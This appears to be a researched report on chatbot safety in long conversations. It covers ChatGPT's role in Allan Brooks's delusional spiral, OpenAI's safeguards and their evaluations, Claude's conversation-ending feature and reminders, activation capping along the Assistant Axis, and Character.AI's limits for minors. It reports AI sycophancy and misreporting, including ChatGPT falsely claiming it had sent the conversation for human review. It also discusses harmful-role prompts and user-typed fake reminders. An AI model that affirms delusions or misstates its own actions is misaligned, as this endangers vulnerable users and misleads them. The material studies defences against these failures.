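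OpenAI did not say how long such conversations were or how often this happened. Its warning is worth taking seriously because it can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. However, the example does not show whether the cause was the accumulated history, the user's persistence or a constant risk per turn.

Clearing the history would also delete the user's mention of suicide, whereas OpenAI was already working to make ChatGPT respond appropriately in a new chat to someone who had expressed suicidal intent in an earlier one.

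### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published its statement the day the family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued the company. The suit claims wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. Such a block would respond to what a user writes, even in a short conversation.

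These are allegations, and the court decisions reported so far concern how to manage the litigation. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases, including Raine's, to be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected 50 or more in litigation that could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

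In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment while the facts emerge in court. OpenAI's August statement describes a general weakness, but it does not establish what happened in Raine's conversations or what caused his death.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, brought another of the coordinated cases. His experience is unusually well documented because he gave his full transcripts to The New York Times and later to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher.

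In May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He spent about 300 hours talking to it over the next 21 days, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the encryption protecting global payments.

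Eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and it reassured him each time. It also falsely claimed to have cracked encryption in a simulation and urged him to warn the authorities. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), ChatGPT also encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands and that signals from his future self were evidence he could not die.

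Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has happened in the scene. After days of supposed breakthroughs, a suggestion to get some sleep would not have fitted the story. Her comparison describes in-context learning in less technical terms, and it explains why asking the same chatbot for a reality check was a poor test.

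When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. It claimed to have sent the conversation for human review, which it could not do. OpenAI's support staff then answered Brooks's own report with advice about personalisation settings.

Adler ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed and made public as part of research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's uniqueness. It is unclear whether OpenAI was using these classifiers on live conversations at the time.

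The warning signs must have appeared early. The transcript contains just over 5,000 exchanges, so if the classifiers labelled 85% of the replies as unwavering agreement, they left only about 750 unlabelled. Even if those all came at the start, the labels would have begun within about three days at Brooks's average pace. But a company would need to know how often the same classifiers flag ordinary chats. ChatGPT was generally too agreeable that spring, and if the classifiers had flagged most users, they would not have distinguished Brooks from the others.

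### What a cap would have interrupted

Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day, and about 240 turns a day if each exchange was one turn. The table shows how Bing Chat's first and last limits would apply at that pace.

| Limit | Effect on about 5,000 turns over 21 days |
|---|---|
| 5 turns per session | About 1,000 restarts, one every 18 minutes of use |
| 30 turns per session | About 170 restarts, one every 1 hour and 48 minutes of use |
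| 50 turns per day | About 1,050 turns in total, a reduction of 79% |
| 300 turns per day | Little change, except on unusually busy days |

The lower daily limit would have given Brooks back much of the time he was losing. He was skipping meals, staying up late and neglecting his work. But when he reached the usage limit on the free version of ChatGPT in the first week, he paid $20 a month for more. A limit that users can pay to remove does little to protect someone who, like Brooks, believes his ideas are worth millions.

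Session caps would have helped only if Brooks had come back to a chatbot that did not reinforce his delusion. Some evidence suggests that a chatbot with no record of the earlier conversation would have challenged it. Near the end, Brooks described the whole theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and this led him to confront ChatGPT again.

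The journalists then gave excerpts from the transcript to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and asked each for the next reply. Both went along with the delusion, wherever in the conversation they started. The test was informal, and Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini, but it suggests the conversation's content mattered more than the choice of chatbot.

It also suggests that very little history was needed, because each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages, or about ten turns. The same thing could still have happened under a cap of 30 turns. A cap on context would probably not have helped either, unless it was very low. At three-quarters of a word per token, the transcript comes to about 1.4 million tokens, too many even for a million-token window. ChatGPT must have had only part of the transcript in context, and the delusion continued anyway.

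Adler recommends gently nudging users to end long sessions and start fresh chats (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). ChatGPT's memory complicates this because it means a new chat is "actually not fresh", as Toner puts it.

How much a new chat restores ChatGPT's safeguards depends on what its memory contains. Simon Willison, a software developer who often starts new chats to escape a model's mistakes, had worried that memory would bring them back. He was reassured by notes reporting that an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory carried over selected messages from the user but none of the chatbot's replies. Leaving out the replies would help with a coding error but less with a delusion, because Brooks's own messages described the formula and his mission. OpenAI has since changed how memory works.

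If ChatGPT suggested starting a new chat, it would therefore need to turn memory off for that chat. It could also invite the user to state the whole claim in one message and ask what is wrong with it, as Brooks did with Gemini.

Hard limits are particularly risky for people in distress because they may cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. According to a lawsuit described in Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from a manic user in 48 hours. At an even pace, a limit of 300 turns a day would have stopped that user after about ten hours. It is impossible to tell whether the user would then have slept, called a friend or turned to a different chatbot. A company that imposes such a limit should at least make sure that the last message tells the user how to get help from a person.

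The problem can also make conversations longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined the logs of nineteen heavy users and found that a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. A monitor that reacted to such messages could intervene before the conversation reached a length cap.

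### Break reminders

OpenAI introduced break reminders on 4 August 2025. During long ChatGPT sessions, the company uses a pop-up to ask users whether "this is a good time for a break". One button lets them keep chatting, and another lets them say that the reminder was helpful. OpenAI writes in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it will keep adjusting the timing, but does not specify how long a session must last before the reminder appears.

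OpenAI's announcements include no data on whether people stop when they see the reminder, come back sooner or feel better, so it is hard to credit the reminders with reducing harm. Some laws now require similar reminders for minors and users of companion chatbots, which makes the lack of evidence more important.

The pop-up probably has a small effect, because the user can dismiss it with one click and nothing in it would make a false belief less convincing. Someone who thinks national security depends on the next message is unlikely to stop because of it. The reminder might work better for a person who has simply lost track of time.

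Session length may also be the wrong trigger for break reminders. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length does. Someone who opens ChatGPT forty times a day for two minutes at a time may never see a reminder.

OpenAI's commercial aims also favor limiting long sessions. Andrea Vallone, then a safety research lead at the company, told The New York Times that OpenAI wanted people to return regularly but not to use ChatGPT for hours on end. Break reminders serve that aim, but they don't limit frequent short visits.

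### Retraining GPT-5

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's answers or rating their safety. The company also began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version of GPT-5 with the August version. The table shows how often an automated grader found that a reply complied with OpenAI's policies.

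| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |

On the two self-harm tests, the failure rate fell by a little under half. These scores do not measure how safety changes with length, so OpenAI also built a set of long conversations, described in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In tests where the user sought instructions for self-harm or suicide, the October version was safer than the August version, and its safety held up better as the conversation continued. OpenAI estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations.

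OpenAI based these long conversations on real situations and selected them because they were likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in everyday use should be well below 5%. But the selection may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests of emotional reliance and psychosis around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would score better on such a test. OpenAI does not say which models' failures guided its choice of long conversations.

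OpenAI does not define "reliability" or say how many turns the conversations had. The 95% figure could be the share of whole conversations without an unsafe reply, which would be a strong result. It could also be the share of replies that are safe. In that case, if each reply had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 50 replies would contain at least one unsafe reply 92% of the time.

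Other evidence suggests that the improvement is real. In difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its standards became 65% less common in recent live traffic on the same subjects. Even experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when judging these replies.

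The update seems to have made ChatGPT only slightly worse for ordinary users. On a test of factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI does not say whether the safety training caused these changes.

A turn cap for everyone would have affected far more people than those at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Based on the 800 million weekly users mentioned in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, that is about 1.2 million people a week. That is a large number to leave unprotected, but the cap would also restrict the other 99.85% of users.

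### Safety summaries

Better training does not help if the model has no access to the warning signs. Suppose someone writes on Monday about wanting to die, then starts a new chat on Wednesday and asks an ambiguous question about medication, which looks routine without Monday's conversation.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries to deal with this. These are short factual notes about earlier parts of a user's conversations that bear on safety. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and may then calm the situation, withhold details or direct the user to help.

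OpenAI keeps the summaries for "a limited time" but does not say how long. Mental health experts advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and how long that context should affect replies.

OpenAI tested the summaries together with new training in recognising risks that emerge gradually. It reports how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response, but not the rates themselves. If the gains are relative, they limit how high the earlier rates could have been, because no rate can exceed 100%. For example, a rate that rose by half must have started at 67% or lower.

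| Test | Type of harm | Gain | Highest possible earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier rates were even lower. Either way, the model had failed at least a third of the long self-harm tests before the update. That is surprising, because seven months earlier OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. The tests were different, though, and the May tests focused on requests whose meaning depended on something said earlier. A high score on one set of long conversations does not guarantee a high score on another.

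The results across several conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. They are the best evidence that the summaries help, since a new chat would otherwise lack the earlier context, but OpenAI does not separate the effect of the summaries from that of the training.

OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries in everyday chats. Using the summaries is therefore much less disruptive for users than ending the whole conversation. But this result is an average over ordinary use, so it does not show how the change feels to someone who once mentioned suicide and now gets more cautious answers to harmless questions.

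### Keeping the warning signs, and the cost in privacy

Ordinary memory can carry a user's delusion into a new chat along with the useful details. A safety summary is supposed to keep only the facts that warrant caution, including disclosures that a reset would erase.

A company could therefore combine a reset with a safety summary. The new session would start without the chatbot's old replies but with a note that the user had recently talked about suicide. OpenAI's tests across several conversations resemble this arrangement, but they don't compare it with continuing the original conversation, so they don't show whether the reset itself helps.

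The summaries currently cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Brooks's belief in his formula would probably not have triggered one, though a note that he had asked for dozens of reality checks and was skipping meals would have helped any model respond to him in a new chat.

Safety summaries reduce users' privacy. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide to the subject, explains that people expect confidentiality when they discuss suicidal thoughts, but that preventing suicide often requires sharing information. Someone who starts a new chat may be trying to leave a painful conversation behind, but the company keeps a record of that conversation and uses it to shape later replies. Users who know this may not disclose the warning signs that the summaries are meant to preserve.

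The summaries can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note that records a novelist's research as a personal crisis could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious for as long as the note lasts. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether users can read, correct or delete their summaries. Still, a short note, especially one that expires soon, is less intrusive than giving the model the full transcript.

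### Independent tests of newer models

Adler has pointed out that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. Outside researchers have since tested several newer OpenAI models and found clear improvement, though conversation length still had some effect.

The most direct evidence on length comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm, most of them originally with GPT-4o, and had other models write the next reply. Most excerpts had up to 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

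The table compares two OpenAI models on the short excerpts. The last column gives the estimated effect of adding 100 earlier messages, from the researchers' analysis of GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour in replies | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Effect of 100 more messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 50.3% | 15.6% | About 4 points more |
| Presenting itself as a friend, partner or similar | 36.0% | 11.1% | About 6 points more |
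| Sycophancy | 35.5% | About 21% | No clear change |
| Helping with harm | 6.7% | Under 1% | No clear change |

On delusional content, the newer model performed 35 points better than the older one, and its performance fell by about four points with 100 extra messages. Model training therefore made a much larger difference than a cap preventing those extra messages could have. But length still had an effect, and very long conversations like Brooks's contain thousands of messages.

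The estimates control for how often the chatbot had shown the behaviour earlier in the conversation, so copying its own past replies cannot be the whole explanation. The user's messages could contribute, since people may express their beliefs more forcefully as a conversation goes on.

Eighteen people are too few to represent everyone at risk, and the automated judge agreed with human labels only about 78% of the time. The method also makes each model continue a conversation that another model has already handled badly. A newer model might never have let the conversation reach that point, although a user who switches models mid-chat could create the same situation.

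Delusions can also hide a risk of self-harm. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), several smaller open-weight models that responded safely to a disclosure of self-harm often validated it when the user presented it as part of a delusion. Presenting it this way had almost no effect on GPT-5.5. Telling models to assess the user's distress did not solve the problem, but telling them to check for delusions and giving them guidance on how to respond helped. A monitor that looks only for distress could miss such cases at any conversation length.

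In 2025, OpenAI gave an example in which a good first answer gives way to a bad later one, and a 2026 study found a similar pattern in several chatbots. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues had a simulated user disclose suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots and refuse every suggestion of outside help. The first reply recommended such help in 99.7% of 2,550 conversations. In at least half of their conversations, eight of the chatbots stopped recommending it after a single refusal.

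In both OpenAI product lines that the researchers could compare across versions, the newer model stopped recommending help after about half as many refusals from the user as the older one did. It is unclear whether this made the newer models less safe, since repeating a hotline number ten times may only annoy someone. The researchers would rather see chatbots ask what is stopping the person from getting help, but the chatbots almost never did. The models often stopped recommending help at the second reply, which is far too early for any practical turn cap to prevent.

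The same audit shows how useful a conversation's history can be. After the refusals, the user changed the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history, but 90.7% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna still included a question about the user's safety. That may be excessive, but after a reset, the model would have had no context to prompt such questions.

Nepal et al. and Moore et al. tested models through developer access, without ChatGPT's memory or safety summaries. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim et al., 2026) tested the public apps, using simulated users who were thinking about suicide or planning it. GPT-5.5 was among the two safest systems tested, averaging 2.1 harmful behaviours per conversation compared with 15.1 for the companion apps, but 48.3% of its conversations contained at least one. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, judged the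 conversations using a list of harmful behaviours that ranged from giving dangerous instructions to playing down the user's feelings.

Each of those conversations lasted only 20 turns, so Bing Chat's final limit of 30 would not have interrupted any of them. The researchers had tried lengths of 10 to 30 turns and found that most conversations settled into a pattern by about turn 15.

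## Claude: ending a conversation, reminding the model and limiting drift

A company can also intervene during a conversation without limiting its length. Anthropic lets some Claude models end abusive conversations, and adds reminders to users' messages in long conversations. Researchers working with Anthropic have tested a way to keep a model's internal activity close to its usual pattern, though so far only on other companies' open-weight models.

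### Ending abusive conversations

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude may do so when the user asks it to, or as a last resort if the user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect them. The user can't send more messages in that chat but can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, so that they don't lose important long conversations.

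Anthropic let Claude end conversations mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. It is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but it considers a way out of distressing conversations an easy precaution in case it does. In tests before release, Opus 4 strongly preferred not to help with harmful tasks and tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could. It also showed "a pattern of apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content. These observations of the model's behaviour cannot establish whether it felt anything.

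The feature has an important weakness as a safety control: the model decides when to use it. It works only while the model still detects that something is wrong. A model that has begun to comply, as those in Salmani and Lewis's study often did, is unlikely to end the chat. Allan Brooks was not abusive, so a similar feature in ChatGPT would probably not have cut short his three-week conversation.

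Letting Claude end a conversation can reduce the number of attempts a persistent user gets in one session, but the user can easily continue by editing an earlier message. Editing the message just before Claude's final refusals removes those refusals from the context and keeps everything that came earlier, whereas a reset would clear the earlier messages too.

The table shows how Claude's ability to end chats and a 30-turn cap (Bing Chat's last limit) would probably affect four invented conversations.

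| Conversation | Claude can end chats | Cap of 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| A user repeats a harmful request for 10 turns despite refusals | Claude can end the chat | No effect |
| A novelist revises a chapter over 80 turns | No effect | Two restarts |
| A model encourages a friendly user's delusion for 200 turns | No effect | Six restarts |
| A user mentions suicidal intent at turn 30 | Claude should continue | The session ends |

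The last row reflects Anthropic's instruction that Claude not end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A turn cap applies to these users too unless the company adds an exception. However, Claude has to recognise the risk, which may be difficult when someone in crisis is also insulting it.

Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, even when they discuss highly controversial subjects. It calls the feature an ongoing experiment, and its announcement gives no figures for how often Claude ends chats or does so wrongly. A journalist tried to trigger the feature for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but Claude kept chatting. This is consistent with a high threshold for ending chats, but a single attempt provides little evidence about the error rate.

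The instructions have also changed since then. The system prompt for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, allowed it to end a chat after a single warning if the user was mistreating it. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic left this permission out of the published prompt for Fable 5.1. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model said that an unpublished part of its prompt called for several attempts at redirection before the warning. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but if this account is right, outsiders cannot check the current rules by reading the published prompt.

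### Reminding the model of its instructions

Anthropic's long-conversation reminder is meant for the model, unlike ChatGPT's break reminders, which are for the user. Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message. The system prompts that Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in autumn 2025 explain that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". They instruct Claude to follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise to continue normally.

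A reminder directly counters the dilution of early instructions. Placing it after the user's text should help, as it did for the refusal example that Chen and colleagues used against many-shot jailbreaking. But a reminder leaves the rest of the conversation in place, so if a model is imitating its own earlier agreement with a delusion, the reminder may work only partly, like the recaps in Laban and colleagues' experiments.

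Anthropic's published prompts do not give the length at which the reminder appears. In the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, published in *System Prompts*, Anthropic says only that it sends its various reminders when a classifier reacts to a message or some other condition applies. Codependent AI, a blog by a user of AI companions, lists both a length threshold and classifiers as triggers for this reminder and notes that users cannot see it in the chat. The blog is a weak source for how Anthropic's software works, but it shows why the reminder can confuse people, since the model's behaviour changes in response to text that they did not write and cannot read.

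Users have complained that Claude's tone changes partway through long chats. The 2025 reminder may be one reason. Unverified copies of it contain instructions about wellbeing, but also instructions not to begin with praise and not to use emojis unless the user asks for them. Someone who has been joking with Claude for hours could find the next reply colder, even though nothing in the conversation called for a change. These complaints are anecdotal, so they do not show how common the problem is.

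A reminder triggered by length will appear in many harmless conversations. It does much less harm than a turn cap, because the user keeps the whole conversation and Claude can ignore irrelevant instructions. But Claude has to judge which instructions are relevant, and a rule about style could seem relevant to almost any reply. Following such a rule could suddenly change Claude's tone, which people in distress might read as rejection.

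Reminders also create a security problem, because a user can type text that looks like one. Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about such text if it encourages Claude to act against its values, and promises never to send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions. This promise makes fake reminders less useful to attackers. It also means that genuine reminders can make Claude stricter during a conversation but can't relax its restrictions, even if an earlier warning proves unfounded.

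Anthropic has since softened the permanent instructions on mental health. The autumn 2025 prompts told Claude to share its concerns about a user's loss of contact with reality "without either sugar coating them or being infantilizing". By November 2026, the prompt for Opus 5 told Claude to raise its concerns kindly, without reviewing its own earlier behaviour, and not to treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality. Anthropic does not explain why it made these changes, but they should reduce false alarms and hurtful replies.

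Under another instruction in the Opus 5 prompt, Claude should judge everything it has produced in a conversation together if the user might be designing a weapon or planning an attack. It should stop even if each step seemed minor and a summary of an earlier session shows that it has already helped. This guards against users splitting a harmful goal over several turns and against Claude imitating its past concessions. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 had no such instruction. Repeating it in a reminder would be sensible.

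Some models' instructions still included the long-conversation reminder in November 2026. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists it, as does the prompt Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 on the same day. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) lists the other reminders but not this one. Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.8, so Anthropic does not seem to be phasing the reminder out. The published prompts contain no results on whether the reminder makes replies safer, but Anthropic could test this by withholding it from a random sample of long conversations.

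Developers who build products on Claude can now use a similar method. Anthropic lets them insert a system message that the model sees for one turn and that takes up no space in the context afterward. If the reminders stayed in the context, repeating a 500-token reminder for 100 turns would add 50,000 tokens to a conversation whose length is the reason for the reminders.

### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

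A reminder helps if the model has lost track of its instructions. The model may also drift from the helpful character that its training gave it, even without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes.

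They first had each model play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per character. After discarding answers in which the model had not taken on the role, they averaged the activations for each character. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model in its normal role as an assistant.

They then looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as analysts and consultants, with the normal assistant very close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activation minus the characters' average, which gives a similar direction. A model's position on the axis indicates how closely its current activations resemble the normal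 assistant's.

Pushing the activations along this axis changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence that the axis plays a causal role in it. When the researchers had Qwen play an economist, pushed it away from the assistant end and asked where it came from, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing models towards the assistant end made them less likely to comply when a prompt told them to play a character who would help with harmful requests.

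### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models tested stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

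The conversations had the same maximum length, so the difference came mainly from their content. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, pressure to reflect on their own nature and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it.

The researchers also tested how well the content of a user's latest message predicted the model's next position. The content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. If so, a reset alone may achieve little, because a user who starts the new session with an equally emotional message could immediately move the model away again.

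One of their examples also shows a model recovering without a reset. Instructed to play an information broker involved in insider trading, Qwen moved away from the assistant end and gave unethical advice. The user then asked several ordinary practical questions, and Qwen moved back to its normal range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated attempts, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

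These findings don't rule out harm from accumulated history. What a user writes at turn 15 depends on the previous 14 turns, and a model can encourage a delusion without a large change in character. A reset could still interrupt the influence of the chatbot's own earlier messages, an influence that Mehta and colleagues found in real chat logs.

Position on the axis is also only a rough guide to harm. Lu and colleagues used an opening turn in character to move models to different positions, then asked a harmful question. Models that started near the assistant end rarely gave harmful replies. Across all openings, position correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies.

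### Limiting drift inside the model

Activation capping prevents a model from moving too far from the assistant end. At selected layers of the model, the software replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the threshold. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum for this position. For example, when v has length 1 and τ is 10, the formula moves an activation at position 6 by 4 units towards the assistant end and leaves one at position 12 unchanged.

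Capping also places no limit on the length of the conversation, and the model still reads the full history. Capping blocks one way that history can lead to harmful replies, but it does not remove the messages that cause the drift.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. They report that harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary of the research puts the drop at roughly 50%. Overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some rose slightly.

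Many attacks would still have succeeded. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. The researchers also used these tests to choose the threshold and the layers, which may make the results look better than they would on new prompts. More importantly, because the prompts assigned the harmful character at the start, the 60% figure does not measure how well capping prevents drift over a long conversation.

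The evidence on longer conversations comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama presented itself as a companion and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously and Llama recognised the user's distress. These are large improvements in serious cases, but there are too few cases to estimate a success rate, and the replayed messages did not change in response to the new replies.

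Capping may also interfere with harmless conversations. The chosen threshold is close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies, so if those replies are spread evenly around their average, capping would alter about half of them, although Anthropic describes it as leaving most behaviour untouched. The test scores suggest that the changes are usually too small to matter. However, none of the four tests measures creative writing or role-play, where users may want the model to move away from the assistant persona. Capped Qwen could still play the information broker while refusing to give harmful advice, but capping might make villains in fiction duller.

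No company is known to have tested activation capping in a deployed chatbot, and Lu and colleagues call preparing it for deployment an open challenge. The models they tested were well behind the best available at the time and did not reason before answering. Their simulated users may also have behaved differently from real ones. The method requires access to a model's activations, so a developer using Claude or ChatGPT through an ordinary API could not add it.

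The axis might be useful sooner as a warning signal. Lu and colleagues suggest measuring a model's position during deployment to detect drift. A company could then send a reminder or offer a reset when the model drifted from its usual character, much as ERGO resets a conversation when the model becomes less certain. This would not interrupt a 200-turn coding session, and it might flag an emotional conversation within its first 15 turns. It would also flag philosophical discussions and fiction in which the model was behaving well, so the company would need to check the replies before intervening.

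## Time limits and break reminders for minors and companion chatbots

A company can enforce a time cap without detecting harmful messages or changes in the model's behaviour, but it must know which users the cap covers. The best-known example is Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play characters, most of them created by other users. On 29 October 2025, it limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and announced that it would end open-ended chat for them by 25 November.

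### From two hours a day to a ban

The cap was a temporary step towards the ban. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company said the limit would start at two hours and "ramp down" over the following weeks, but did not say what the later limits would be. In the week the ban began, Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that access had started to ramp down for most teenagers only the day before. If so, most of them went from two hours a day to no access within days.

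In a statement quoted by Movieguide, Character.AI cited news reports and regulators' questions about the content teenagers might encounter, as well as broader questions about how teenagers should interact with the technology. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, pointed to OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable. A session cap might have addressed that last concern, but not the others.

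The company was also facing several lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued it in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and blamed his long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. The parties have since settled, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Two families in Texas alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a young user to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. This matters for time limits because a teenager who resents a limit may well complain about it to the chatbot.

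### Age checks and the remaining features

Character.AI first predicted users' ages from their behaviour, including the types of characters they chose to talk to. It immediately moved anyone it judged to be under 18 to the restricted version. According to PiunikaWeb, adults who had been misjudged had to submit a selfie to regain access to the unrestricted version and, if that was inconclusive, show identification through an outside company, Persona.

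An adult mistaken for a minor by the age checks has to prove their age or lose access, while a minor mistaken for an adult can keep chatting without any limit. Garcia called the checks "meaningless without transparency" about how they would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

It is unclear how many minors the company had to find. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court notice in which state attorneys general cite the company's records of more than 21.6 million US accounts. About 2.1 million of these, or one in ten, had a declared age under 18. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied 4,172 users of Character.AI's official community on Discord, a group-chat service, and found that half were between 13 and 17. The figures are not directly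 comparable, because people who join such a community are unusually keen. But the gap could also arise because many minors gave an adult's date of birth, and the attorneys general think the company likely misclassified a significant amount of minors' data.

Under-18s could still generate images and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Character.AI also promised ways to make videos, stories and streams with characters. The attorneys general objected that the ban did not cover the Stories feature, that users could get around it, and that the company or a buyer could reverse it at any time.

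Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for a sale, including restrictions on minors' open-ended chats and age checks that do not rely only on a declared birthday. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract contained none of the nine conditions.

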